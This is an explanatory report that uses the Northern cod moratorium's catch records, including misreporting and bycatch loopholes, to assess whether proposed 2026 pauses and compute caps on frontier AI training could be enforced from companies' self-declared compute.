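# Misreported Catches under the Northern Cod Moratorium and Self-Declared Compute in a Pause on Frontier AI Training

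## The 1992 cod closure and the proposed pause on AI training

Northern cod is the stock of Atlantic cod that lives off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government closed the commercial fishery because the adult stock had collapsed. The closure, which Canadians call the moratorium, was meant to last two years but continued until June 2024. During those 32 years people still caught cod, often legally, and part of their catch never entered the official statistics.

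In the second half of 2026, American legislators, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies proposed plans to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The plans ranged from having a company wait a few weeks before using a new model in its own research to stopping advanced development until a regulator exists. Enforcing nearly any of them requires knowing how much computing each company does and for what purpose, and the first record of that is the company's own. The cod fishery is a long precedent for this problem, because the authorities had to judge compliance with a stop order partly from the industry's own reports.

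### The fishery and its quotas

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), the treaty body that regulates fishing beyond Canada's waters, divides the ocean into numbered areas. Northern cod live in three of them, 2J, 3K and 3L. European crews were fishing there by the early 1500s. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, puts the catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year. Inshore crews worked from small boats with traps, gillnets, longlines and handlines. From the 1950s, powerful trawlers could also reach the dense shoals that gathered to spawn on the outer continental shelf, and until 1977 foreign trawlers took most of the fish. Landings reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968 but had fallen to 139,000 by 1978.

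A total allowable catch (TAC) is the maximum weight of fish that fleets may legally take from a stock in a year. Managers first set one for Northern cod in 1973, but it was too high to limit fishing. In 1974 the TAC was 657,000 tonnes and the fleets caught about 372,000. Quotas began to matter after 1 January 1977, when Canada claimed control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles. From 1984, Canadian policy centred on a target called F0.1, which in practice meant landing about 16% of the exploitable stock each year.

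A rule of that kind depends on an accurate estimate of the stock. The quota of 266,000 tonnes that held for most of 1984 to 1988 corresponds, at 16%, to an exploitable stock of about 1.66 million tonnes. If the stock were half that size, the same quota would take 32% of it. In early 1989 federal scientists concluded that they had underestimated how heavily the fleets were fishing, that the stock was smaller than they had believed, and that keeping to the target would require a TAC of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000 tonnes to "minimize job losses". In March 1990 a review panel under Leslie Harris urged the government to cut the yearly rate of fishing mortality to 0.30 at once and to 0.20 as soon as possible. (With no other deaths, those rates would remove about 26% and 18% of the fish in a year.) The government accepted the panel's principles but declined to cut the 1990 quota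 any further.

Emery's figures for selected years, in thousands of tonnes, run as follows; the catches from 1989 on are provisional.

| Year | TAC | Reported catch, all countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |
| 1992 | 120 | closed in July |

The overshoot in 1989 came from foreign vessels on the "Nose" of the Grand Bank, a fishing ground in division 3L just outside the 200-mile line. NAFO had declared its own moratorium there in 1986, but members could object and keep fishing, and the European Community did not accept the ban. For 1991, Portugal, Spain and Germany reported catches from 3L totalling about 24,500 tonnes. Canadian officials used logbooks and patrol sightings to estimate the Community's catch at 41,900 tonnes, about 17,000 more. Canada was in open dispute with the Community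 over those fish and had reason to estimate high. Even so, the reported total was about 40% below the estimate, which is a large gap, and it arose where a ban was nominally in force.

### The closure of 1992 and the reopening of 2024

By early 1992 the trawlers were finding fewer and smaller fish. In February the government cut the total allowable catch to 120,000 tonnes, which effectively ended the winter offshore season. Assessments that year put the spawning stock, roughly the fish aged seven and over, at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million thirty years earlier. At Canada's request, NAFO's scientists checked the data in June. They agreed that the stock had declined rapidly and was at or near its lowest recorded level, but said the cause was unclear.

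John Crosbie, the federal fisheries minister, announced the two-year closure on 2 July. Protesters tried to break into the room where he was speaking, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, which calls the closure the largest layoff in Canadian history. Nearly 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador lost their jobs. The government offered fishers and plant workers between $225 and $406 a week. Emery lists quotas set too high, unusually cold water and foreign overfishing first among the suspected causes. He writes that seals, weak enforcement and misreporting "may have also contributed". Scientists still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

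The closure was meant to let the stock rebuild, but it did not make all catches of cod illegal. Boats fishing for other species still caught cod, the government allowed people to fish for their own food in some years, and from 2006 it licensed a small inshore commercial fishery, the stewardship fishery, while the moratorium formally continued. Canada had no power to close fisheries outside the 200-mile line, though the European Community agreed in September 1992 not to fish Northern cod the following year.

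The moratorium was meant to last two years but lasted 32. When the government ended it on 26 June 2024, it set a TAC of 18,000 tonnes for Canadian fishers, with a further 5% for other NAFO members. Oceans North's *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024), a statement by a conservation group that opposed the reopening, reports that the fisheries department had added older data to its stock model the previous autumn, which moved the stock from the "critical" zone to the "cautious" one although the number of fish had not changed. The stock had not grown since 2016, and the department's own model gave a 42% chance that it would be back in the critical zone by 2027 even with no fishing. In 2025 the TAC rose to 38,000 tonnes, about a seventh of the quota of the mid-1980s. The department justified the increase by saying that the stock had been "generally stable since 2017", but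 it was stable at a low level, well short of the recovery for which Crosbie had closed the fishery.

### Compute and training runs

Most plans for slowing AI would limit computing the way a total allowable catch (TAC) limits tonnes of fish. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a program feeds it text or other data, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. A training run is the whole of this process, from the first adjustment to the finished model. Compute is the amount of calculation involved, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

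A common rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute used in the training run, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, floating-point operations (FLOP). If one AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100, the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours. A company could complete it in two and a half weeks with 10,000 chips or in nearly six months with 1,000.

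That conversion is a large part of compute's appeal to anyone who wants to measure frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day. Researchers' ideas are hard to count, but chips are expensive physical objects that fill buildings and draw power. The number of chips multiplied by the hours they run limits how much training anyone can do. Compute also drives progress directly. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) notes that a company with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments side by side.

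Every landed cod reduces the stock, whatever the fisher writes down, but an hour of chip time may go to answering a customer's question or to training the next model, and a pause would restrict only the training. A limit on AI development therefore needs a record of what compute is used for as well as how much is used. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketched what such a record might look like for an imaginary company: 64% of compute on research and development that makes models more capable, 19% on serving customers, 7% idle, and small shares for safety work and for screening out misuse. The first category includes training runs, experiments, the generation of training data and the AI agents that do research inside the company, so a rule that covered only one enormous training run would miss much of it.

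### What the 2026 proposals would stop

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down should that ever become necessary. They did not call for a pause. They went to the government because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

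"Pacing" has since become the general word for deliberate slowing, but people use it for quite different things. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that "no one knows what that means". The proposals still fall into recognisable types, and for the comparison with cod it is most useful to sort them by what an inspector would have to find out.

A halt on AI training is the proposal most like the 1992 cod closure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running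 and has set its rules. People who break the ban or the pause could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe a simpler halt, meant as a stopgap, in which companies would temporarily have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. An inspector enforcing a halt has to establish that no forbidden training is happening on any chips the company owns or rents.

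In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His November outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators placed inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under it, the government could also block training runs and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

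Under the speed limit, a company that trained a markedly stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models. Meanwhile, it could continue training and doing research with its older models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, separately from its decision to delay its next large training run. The length of the delay this would cause to AI progress is disputed, and critics think it would be very short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a delay of about four months to superintelligence, a later milestone. Both figures come from modelling by the AI Futures Project or built on its work, so they do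 not confirm each other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. To enforce any such wait, an inspector would need to know which model did which job on which date, which cannot be determined from total chip-hours.

The third type, a cap on research compute, looks most like a TAC. Larsen and Dean would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would instead set minimum shares for serving customers (for example, 70%) and for safety research whose results the company must publish (25%). *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland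 and romeo, 2026), a forum post, rates the cap as equal to or slightly better than a waiting period, and the two together as best. An inspector enforcing a percentage cap must know the company's total compute and be able to trust how each part of it is labelled.

At the start of December, Congress had three broader bills before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, directly addresses the pace of development. It would let a federal testing body set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development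 of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input, so the testing body could use this power to impose a research cap.

### The argument from the cod record

Someone who knows the history of the cod fishery might look at these plans and conclude that companies' own figures cannot support them. Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. Fishers still took cod after the 1992 closure, and part of what they took went unrecorded.
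2. That take defeated the purpose of the closure.
3. A pause on AI training that relies on company records leaves the same openings.
4. No available check, and no relevant difference between fishing and computing, closes them.

Therefore a pause that relies on self-declared compute would fail in the same way.

The first premise is a factual claim, but the evidence for it needs sorting by date. The best evidence of misreporting, including the gap in the European figures for 1991, comes from before July 1992, when fleets had quotas to exceed and could hide the excess in a large legal catch. In a closed fishery, people have different reasons to misreport and fewer opportunities to do so.

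The second premise, that unrecorded catches kept the stock from recovering, is harder to establish. Some catches did go unrecorded, but cold water, scarce food or seals could have kept the numbers down instead. Much of the later catch was also legal and recorded. If that legal catch did the damage, honest record-keeping would not have helped, and the lesson for AI is about the exemptions written into a pause.

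Some people who want a slowdown support the third premise. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that essentially any limit on the inputs to AI research can be evaded by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. He took this as a reason to have outside auditors check the companies' figures, and Larsen and Dean's cap relies on such audits. Amodei calls evaluators inside the companies the key step for making any commitment verifiable. The SAFE AI Act would install government evaluators, and the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations.

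According to the fourth premise, none of those checks can work, so a single working check would refute it. None of these plans proposes to rely permanently on a company's word, but one of them might have to for a time. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Companies could therefore receive a halt order before the evaluators arrived.

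## How much cod was landed after the closure

The government's own figures confirm the argument's first premise, that people went on catching cod after 2 July 1992. Most of the catch in those figures was legal. *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) describes John Crosbie's order as a ban on commercial "directed" fishing, meaning fishing by crews who set out to catch cod for sale. The ban left food fishing and bycatch (cod caught by boats after other species) legal, and the recorded catch did not fall to zero in any year of the moratorium.

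*Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) lists the fisheries department's figures for every year from 1954 to 2023. The table below gives those from 1991 on, in tonnes, with the main legal sources of the catch.

| Year | Reported landings | TAC | Main legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 172,012 | 190,000 | Full commercial fishery |
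| 1992 | 40,956 | 0 from July | Commercial fishery to 2 July; food fishery; bycatch |
| 1993 | 11,392 | 0 | Unrestricted food fishery; bycatch |
| 1994 | 1,314 | 0 | Restricted food fishery; bycatch |
| 1995 | 413 | 0 | Sentinel fishing; bycatch |
| 1996 | 1,875 | 0 | Food fishery; sentinel fishing; bycatch |
| 1997 | 877 | 0 | Sentinel fishing; bycatch |
| 1998 | 4,507 | 4,000 | Small commercial fishery; food fishery; sentinel fishing; bycatch |
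| 1999 | 8,526 | 9,000 | As in 1998 |
| 2000 | 5,430 | 7,000 | As in 1998 |
| 2001 | 6,969 | 5,600 | As in 1998 |
| 2002 | 4,249 | 5,600 | As in 1998 |
| 2003 | 994 | 0 | Sentinel fishing; bycatch; dead and dying fish |
| 2004 | 649 | 0 | Sentinel fishing; bycatch |
| 2005 | 1,331 | 0 | Sentinel fishing; bycatch |
| 2006–2015 | 2,701 to 4,870 a year | None set | Stewardship fishery; food fishery; sentinel fishing; bycatch |
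| 2016–2023 | 9,456 to 12,998 a year | None set | As in 2006–2015 |

Reported landings fell by more than 99% between 1991 and 1994. Recorded landings from 1993 to 2023 total about 175,000 tonnes, roughly what the fleets landed in 1991 alone, and half of that total dates from 2016 or later. By the standards of the old fishery, the closure held. These totals don't show whether catches of this size could still harm so small a stock.

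### The first eighteen months

Crews caught most of the 40,956 tonnes for 1992 before the closure. The department's monthly figures show 23,474 tonnes from January to June and 5,428 from July to December. The remaining 12,000 tonnes or so are not assigned to a month, probably because the annual total includes two estimates made outside the monthly statistics: 5,000 tonnes for the food fishery after the closure, and a Canadian surveillance estimate of the foreign catch. Even if all the undated fish came ashore after the closure on 2 July, 57% of the year's landings would predate the closure.

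The 1993 total of 11,392 tonnes is a better measure of fishing under the closure. Foreign vessels took about a fifth of it, again by Canadian estimate, and the food fishery took much of the rest. The department added 5,053 tonnes for food fishing to what was already in the Canadian statistics. Handlines, the usual gear of people fishing for food, account for 8,731 of the 8,965 tonnes the department lists that year for gear other than trawls.

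*Biology, fishery and status of the 2GH and 2J3KL (northern) cod stocks* (Lilly and Murphy, 2004) explains why landings continued after the commercial fishery closed. People in Newfoundland had always fished for food with baited hooks and jiggers (weighted lures jerked up and down), and no rule limited them. Each year officials estimated this catch and added it to the commercial landings. The government ended unrestricted food fishing only at the close of 1993, eighteen months after it closed the commercial fishery. In 1994 recorded landings fell by almost nine-tenths, with the Canadian catch near zero and the foreign catch gone from the figures.

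### Food fishing, sentinel fishing and bycatch

After 1993 the government decided each year whether to open the food fishery and for how long. The food fishery supplied 1,300 of the 1,314 tonnes recorded in 1994 and nothing in 1995. In 1996 it opened for two weekends, and people landed 1,155 tonnes, nearly three times the recorded catch of the year before. Each person could keep ten groundfish (cod and other fish that live near the bottom) a day, and each boat could bring in 50 a trip. But a boat could make more than one trip a day, and there was no limit on the total catch.

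*Évaluation du stock de morue (Gadus morhua) dans les divisions 2J3KL* (Lilly, Brattey and colleagues, 2005) lists the seasons that followed. The food fishery was closed in 1997 and opened for one weekend in 1998, six days in 1999 and eight in 2000. In 2001 the government instead opened the season for 64 days but issued each licence holder only 30 fish tags. In 2002 the season lasted 53 days and the limit was 15 cod per licence holder.

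Sentinel fishing began in 1995. Local crews fish at chosen places along the coast so that scientists can track how plentiful cod are on the traditional inshore grounds and collect fish to measure and age. The catches are small, but they made up much of the total when landings were lowest, with 275 of the 413 tonnes landed in 1995 and 296 tonnes in 1996.

Bycatch of cod continued throughout. Inshore, cod was caught in gillnets set for lumpfish and winter flounder, in herring nets and in capelin traps. Offshore, Canadian boats caught some while fishing for yellowtail flounder and Greenland halibut, and foreign trawlers just beyond the 200-mile line took between 20 and 80 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2003. Recorded bycatch came to about 14 tonnes in 1994, 138 in 1995 and 422 in 1996. The department includes all recorded bycatch in its totals, but Lilly and colleagues warn that some goes unrecorded.

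### The quotas of 1998 to 2002

In 1998 the government reopened a commercial fishery for boats under 65 feet, working inshore with nets and lines. For five years the fishery again had a TAC, and landings exceeded it twice. Fishers landed 4,507 tonnes in 1998 against a limit of 4,000 (13% over), and 6,969 tonnes in 2001 against a limit of 5,600 (24% over). Landings stayed below the limit in the other three years, and the five-year total was about 29,700 tonnes out of a permitted 31,200.

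The larger overrun probably had more to do with the food fishery than with the commercial boats. *An assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Lilly, Shelton and colleagues, 2003) states that the 2002 quota covered commercial, recreational and sentinel fishing together, and that the commercial fishery took 3,500 of the 4,200 tonnes reported that year. If the government counted the same way in 2001, a longer food season could have pushed the total over the limit without any commercial crew exceeding its share. Handline landings rose from 960 tonnes in 2000 to 2,834 in 2001, when the food season went from eight days to 64, and that increase is bigger than the whole overrun. Commercial crews also used handlines, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from the food fishery, but Lilly and Murphy also single out 2001 as the year when the food fishery's contribution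 was most notable.

Anyone can find both overruns in the official statistics. Landing records can show that a fishery has broken its limit, provided that the fishers report their catch or somebody else counts it.

### The second closure and the flounder nets

Inshore cod declined while the small fishery was open, and in April 2003 the government closed the whole area indefinitely to directed commercial and recreational fishing, allowing only sentinel fishing and bycatch. The recorded total for 2003 was still 994 tonnes, including 780 tonnes from Smith Sound, an inlet of Trinity Bay, where a mass of cod died in unusually cold water that April. People gathered the fish from the surface with gaffs and dipnets, many already dead and others sluggish but alive.

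The department entered these fish in its database under "handline", although nobody had caught them on a line. Lilly and colleagues flagged the error in their 2005 assessment and were unsure whether to call the fish commercial landings or natural deaths. Nearly four-fifths of the 2003 "catch" is therefore not evidence of fishing in any ordinary sense. Of the true bycatch that year, 84 tonnes came from nets set for winter flounder, a shallow-water flatfish.

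For 2004 the government changed the bycatch rules. Each fisher could land up to 2,000 pounds (907 kilograms) of cod bycatch over the season from all groundfish fisheries combined. In the flounder fishery, cod could not exceed "20% or 300 pounds per day". The general limit for other species was 10% or 200 pounds, whichever was greater. If officials applied the flounder rule the same way, a crew could land 300 pounds of cod on a day when it caught hardly any flounder, and seven such days would use up the season's allowance.

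Many crews took most or all of the 2,000 pounds (907 kg) of cod allowed per fisher while nominally fishing for flounder, and in many cases they landed far less flounder than cod. Commercial cod bycatch reached about 520 tonnes, equal to the full allowance of more than 570 fishers. Almost all of it came from the flounder fishery, where nets had brought in 84 tonnes of cod the year before. The flounder season lasted about a month, from 19 July to 20 August.

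Lilly and Murphy write that fishers "took advantage of a change in the by-catch regulations", which fairly describes a small cod fishery operating under another name. The harvesting plan required dockside monitoring of every flounder landing, so the weight of cod may well have been accurate. The by-catch label was misleading, though nobody had to falsify anything to use it. Nobody disputed the tonnage, so stricter checks on it would not have exposed the problem. A limit on AI research that allowed incidental work could be exploited in the same way.

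In 2005 recorded landings doubled to 1,331 tonnes. Gillnets took nearly all of this, mostly in August, which suggests the flounder crews were continuing as before.

### Allowances without a quota

In 2006 the government reopened the food fishery and licensed the inshore stewardship fishery. It gave each commercial licence holder a fixed annual allowance but set no total allowable catch, so the total landed depended on how many holders fished and how much of their allowances they used.

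For ten years, recorded landings stayed below 5,000 tonnes despite there being no overall limit. In 2016 the government introduced weekly catch limits and expanded the fishery, and landings more than doubled, from 4,436 tonnes to 10,105. In 2018 the government restored an overall limit for the stewardship fishery, now called the "maximum authorized harvest", and set it at 9,500 tonnes. From 2021 the limit was 12,999 tonnes. Provisional landings for 2023, including sentinel fishing and bycatch, were 12,998 tonnes.

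The department's table nevertheless lists the TAC as zero for these years, with a footnote about the allowances. A reader who compared the TAC with the landings and missed the footnote would conclude that fishers had landed 13,000 tonnes despite a complete ban, when the government had licensed nearly all of it.

### What the official series can and cannot show

Cod catches under the moratorium fell into four groups: permitted and recorded, permitted with no duty to report, misreported, and illegal. The official series is a good guide only to the first group, which includes the small commercial fishery, the stewardship fishery, sentinel fishing and declared bycatch. For these, it gives the amount and year, and shows where catches exceeded a limit. It is less reliable on which kind of fishing caught the cod, as the Smith Sound and flounder entries show. Some of the detail has since been lost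 because privacy law now bars the department from publishing separate figures for a fishery with fewer than five enterprises, vessels or buyers.

Food fishing has mostly been legal since 2006, but Regular and colleagues note that people who fish for their own use do not have to report their catch. A person may keep five fish a day and a boat 15, and officials regulate the number of fishing days, but nobody counts the total. The series includes food fishery estimates of about 5,000 tonnes a year for 1992 and 1993, but omits the fishery in 2009, 2010 and every year from 2013 to 2023. The figure of 12,998 tonnes for 2023 therefore understates even the legal catch, and scientists have had to infer the missing amount from other evidence.

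Misreported fish appear in the series, but with the wrong weight, species or area, and nobody can tell a false entry from a true one without independent evidence. The department made two corrections to the figure for 1991, the last full year before the closure. It removed 4,000 tonnes that Canadian statistics had placed in division 3L, because the fish came from the neighbouring stock on the southern Grand Bank, and it used surveillance estimates for most of the foreign fleets. Officials could make these corrections only because they had evidence besides the reports.

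Lilly and Murphy state that the department has not added illegal catches to its data and that nobody knows how large they were, though they were rumoured to be large in certain places and at certain times. They also point out that the concept of poaching did not exist in this fishery until unrestricted food fishing ended in 1993. Jigging a few cod for supper that summer was legal, and officials allowed for the catch in their estimate, but doing so on a closed day in 1994 was a crime and the catch was not counted. Some of the steep fall in recorded landings between those two years may therefore be fishing that continued after officials stopped counting it, and the official series does not show how much.

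## How catches stayed out of the record

Official landings statistics show that people kept catching cod after July 1992. Evidence that some of the catch went unrecorded has to come from outside those statistics, and the best of it dates from before the closure. A catch can be left out of the record, or entered under a false description, in five main ways.

| Route | What happens | Effect on the record |
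|---|---|---|
| Non-reporting | A crew lands fish and sells or keeps them without declaring them | The fish are missing |
| Wrong area | A crew declares the right weight but the wrong fishing ground | One stock's catch is too low and another's too high |
| Discarding | A crew throws back dead or dying fish that are too small, spoiled or unwanted | The fish are missing, even if the crew declares everything it lands |
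| Directed catch landed as bycatch | A crew sets out to catch cod but names another species as its target | The weight may be right, but the stated purpose is false |
| Poaching | People fish for cod when or where the law forbids it | The fish are usually missing, since reporting them would be a confession |

Among Canadian crews before the closure, discarding was probably the largest of these, and it did not require anyone to falsify a form.

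### Canadian crews before the closure

Leslie Harris's review panel examined how well the fisheries department counted the fish that crews killed. In *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the panel judged recent records of fish sold to processors reasonably accurate, but it was much less confident about fish that crews caught and did not sell. Fishers told it that losses of small cod in traps equalled 2% to 10% of the weight they kept, and discards from gillnets 2% to 15%. One shrimp captain described hauls with ten pounds of cod for every pound of shrimp, though others reported far less. The panel believed these losses together could "easily exceed" 30,000 tonnes, about 12% of the reported catch for 1989, but it called the total highly speculative.

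The fishers' percentages account for only part of that figure. In 1989 gillnets took about 45,000 tonnes of cod, and fixed gear other than nets and lines, presumably mostly traps, took about 39,000. At the top of both ranges, discards from this gear would come to about 10,600 tonnes. The remaining 20,000 would have had to come from trawlers, from boats fishing for other species and from fish that nobody could process in time. In some years traps brought in more cod than the industry could handle, and Lilly and Murphy report considerable dumping during these gluts.

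The problem probably grew as the stock declined. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, studied how much gear trap and gillnet crews used from 1980 to 1991, how much cod they caught for a given amount of fishing (the catch rate), and how much of the catch went unreported. Fishers reported that catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets. Over the same years crews fished harder, using smaller mesh and bigger traps, leaving gillnets in the water longer, and altering their traps so fewer fish escaped.

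Several of these changes also meant that more fish were killed but never sold. Cod left in a gillnet for days can spoil before the crew hauls in the net, and smaller mesh catches fish too small to sell. Meanwhile, cod of marketable size became scarcer. Hutchings and Ferguson concluded that unreported inshore catches in the late 1980s and early 1990s may have been three times as large as in the early 1980s.

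That estimate is tentative, and its importance depends on the starting level. Tripling unreported catches brings them to 6% of landings if they began at 2%, and to 30% if they began at 10%. Landings still show whether the catch is rising or falling if crews always leave out the same share. But if that share grows even modestly as fish become scarce, the statistics exaggerate any fall in the number of fish killed, and they become less reliable just as managers need them most. Hutchings and Ferguson suggest that rising unreported catches may be a general warning sign of a coming collapse.

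The clearest case of catch recorded in the wrong area is the 4,000 tonnes of southern Grand Bank cod that Canadian statistics for 1991 placed in division 3L. Until Regular and colleagues or their predecessors removed these fish, the error overstated the Northern cod catch by about 2% and left the same weight out of the southern stock's record. A crew that has used up its quota where it is fishing can benefit from reporting a different area, but the correction does not show why these crews misreported.

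Unreported fishing off eastern Canada began long before the moratorium. *New data on reported and unreported marine catches now available online* (2015), an announcement of a University of British Columbia database, describes considerable unreported foreign fishing there between 1950 and the early 1970s. At one point more than half the fish caught went unreported. That figure covers all species, and much of it is discards, so it is a poor guide to how much cod anyone deliberately concealed.

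### Foreign fleets beyond the 200-mile limit

Beyond Canada's 200-mile limit, on fishing grounds such as the Nose of the Grand Bank, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. NAFO ran a joint inspection system there, but under its rules only the flag state could prosecute. If a Canadian inspector found a false logbook on a Spanish trawler, only Spain could bring charges.

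According to *Foreign Overfishing*, a 2002 report by the fisheries committee (FOPO) of Canada's House of Commons, the European Community set its own quotas from 1986 to 1991. These exceeded NAFO's by more than 400% in 1988 and more than 500% in 1989, and by its own figures the Community overfished even those. NAFO had allocated it no Northern cod, yet its fleets took tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Much of this fishing openly defied NAFO and appeared in the Community's own statistics, but by Canadian estimates its fleets also under-reported their catches considerably in 1990 and 1991.

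The flag states' figures came from the fleets whose conduct was in dispute, so Canadian scientists replaced many of those figures with estimates from Canadian surveillance. Patrols can count the ships on a fishing ground and the days they stay, and logbooks show roughly what a ship catches in a day. The Canadian share of landings in the department's table implies a foreign catch of about 50,000 tonnes in 1991, 15,000 in 1992 and 2,400 in 1993, the first full year after the closure.

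These estimates depend on accurate logbooks, and a crew can keep two sets. Canada accused the crew of the Spanish trawler *Estai* of doing so in 1995. The case concerned Greenland halibut, not cod, but it illustrates how much a crew might conceal from an inspector. The crew cut the net loose and fled, but Canadian officers fired across the ship's bow and boarded it in international waters on 9 March. Canada alleged that the crew had fitted the net with an illegal fine-mesh liner, and that a hidden hold contained small halibut and about 26 tonnes of illegally caught American plaice, another flatfish. European officials called the seizure piracy and the allegations fabricated. Canada recovered the net with the liner still inside, but dropped the charges against the ship's master in a settlement that April, so no court ruled on the other allegations.

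Canada had given itself the power to make such a seizure only the year before, and had extended it just a week earlier to Spanish and Portuguese ships fishing for halibut. The settlement introduced stricter enforcement measures, most of which NAFO adopted for its whole area that September. By 1998 Canada was announcing that observers would cover all fishing in the area. Reported violations for all species fell from about 45 a year before 1995 to five in 1995, then rose to 26 in 2001. These figures include only detected violations, so they reflect inspectors' effort as well as crews' behaviour. The FOPO Committee suspected that the true number was much higher.

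Even with better observation, the flag state still decided whether to punish a crew. Patrick Chamut, a fisheries department official, told the committee that observers had documented ships deliberately fishing for species under moratorium, and that some NAFO members were failing to hand over their observers' reports. A United Nations agreement that would let other countries act when a flag state could not or would not do so came into force in December 2001, but only five of NAFO's 18 members had ratified it by the time the committee reported.

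In March 2002 Canadian authorities arrested the Russian trawler *Olga* for allegedly discharging oil, then found 49 tonnes of cod on board. They charged the master and another officer with pollution offences but had to let the ship leave with the fish. Russia promised to bring its own charges. The cod may not have been Northern cod, but it weighed nearly as much as the 50 to 80 tonnes of cod bycatch that all foreign fleets together reported from the Nose each year between 2000 and 2002. The committee thought officials had found the cod only by chance.

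However, most of the committee's evidence of foreign fishing after the closure concerns other stocks. Its list of moratorium stocks that fleets were catching in growing amounts as bycatch includes southern Grand Bank cod, redfish, witch flounder and American plaice, but not Northern cod. The best-documented foreign misreporting of Northern cod is therefore still from 1990 and 1991.

### Discards and bycatch after the closure

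In Canadian waters, the closure ended the large cod fishery in which most discarding had taken place. Shrimp trawlers remained an obvious risk because their fine mesh also catches young cod. From 1993 shrimp crews used the Nordmore grate, a rigid grid inside the trawl that lets shrimp through but guides larger fish to an escape opening. Discards of cod fell sharply, and in divisions 2J and 3K large shrimp vessels discarded an estimated 5 tonnes of cod in 1995 and 13 tonnes in 1996.

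A new fleet of smaller shrimp trawlers began fishing in 1997, and few of their trips carried observers. Lilly and Murphy warn that discards may have risen while the chances of seeing them declined. To check, they obtained new estimates for large and small vessels together, which came to less than 5 tonnes of cod a year across the whole stock area from 1997 to 2003. Research from the autumns of 1995 to 1998 found little overlap between small cod and shrimp in division 3L, which makes the low figures there more plausible.

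Low observer coverage makes the estimates uncertain, but even twenty times their upper limit would be only 100 tonnes, less than 2% of the landings recorded in 2000. The number of fish could matter more than their weight. Regular and colleagues note that a small weight of discards can contain many young cod. For example, five tonnes of fish weighing 50 grams each would be 100,000 fish.

Scientists knew much less about discards inshore, where cod were more common. Lilly and Murphy had no information on how much poor-quality cod the gillnet crews threw away or how many small cod handliners discarded. Dead fish also drop out of gillnets before crews haul them, so even honest crews cannot report them. Some people at stock assessment meetings claimed that the official statistics understated bycatch and discards. Researchers had recently studied cod bycatch specifically in only one inshore fishery,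 which nets herring for bait, and the bycatch there appeared to be small.

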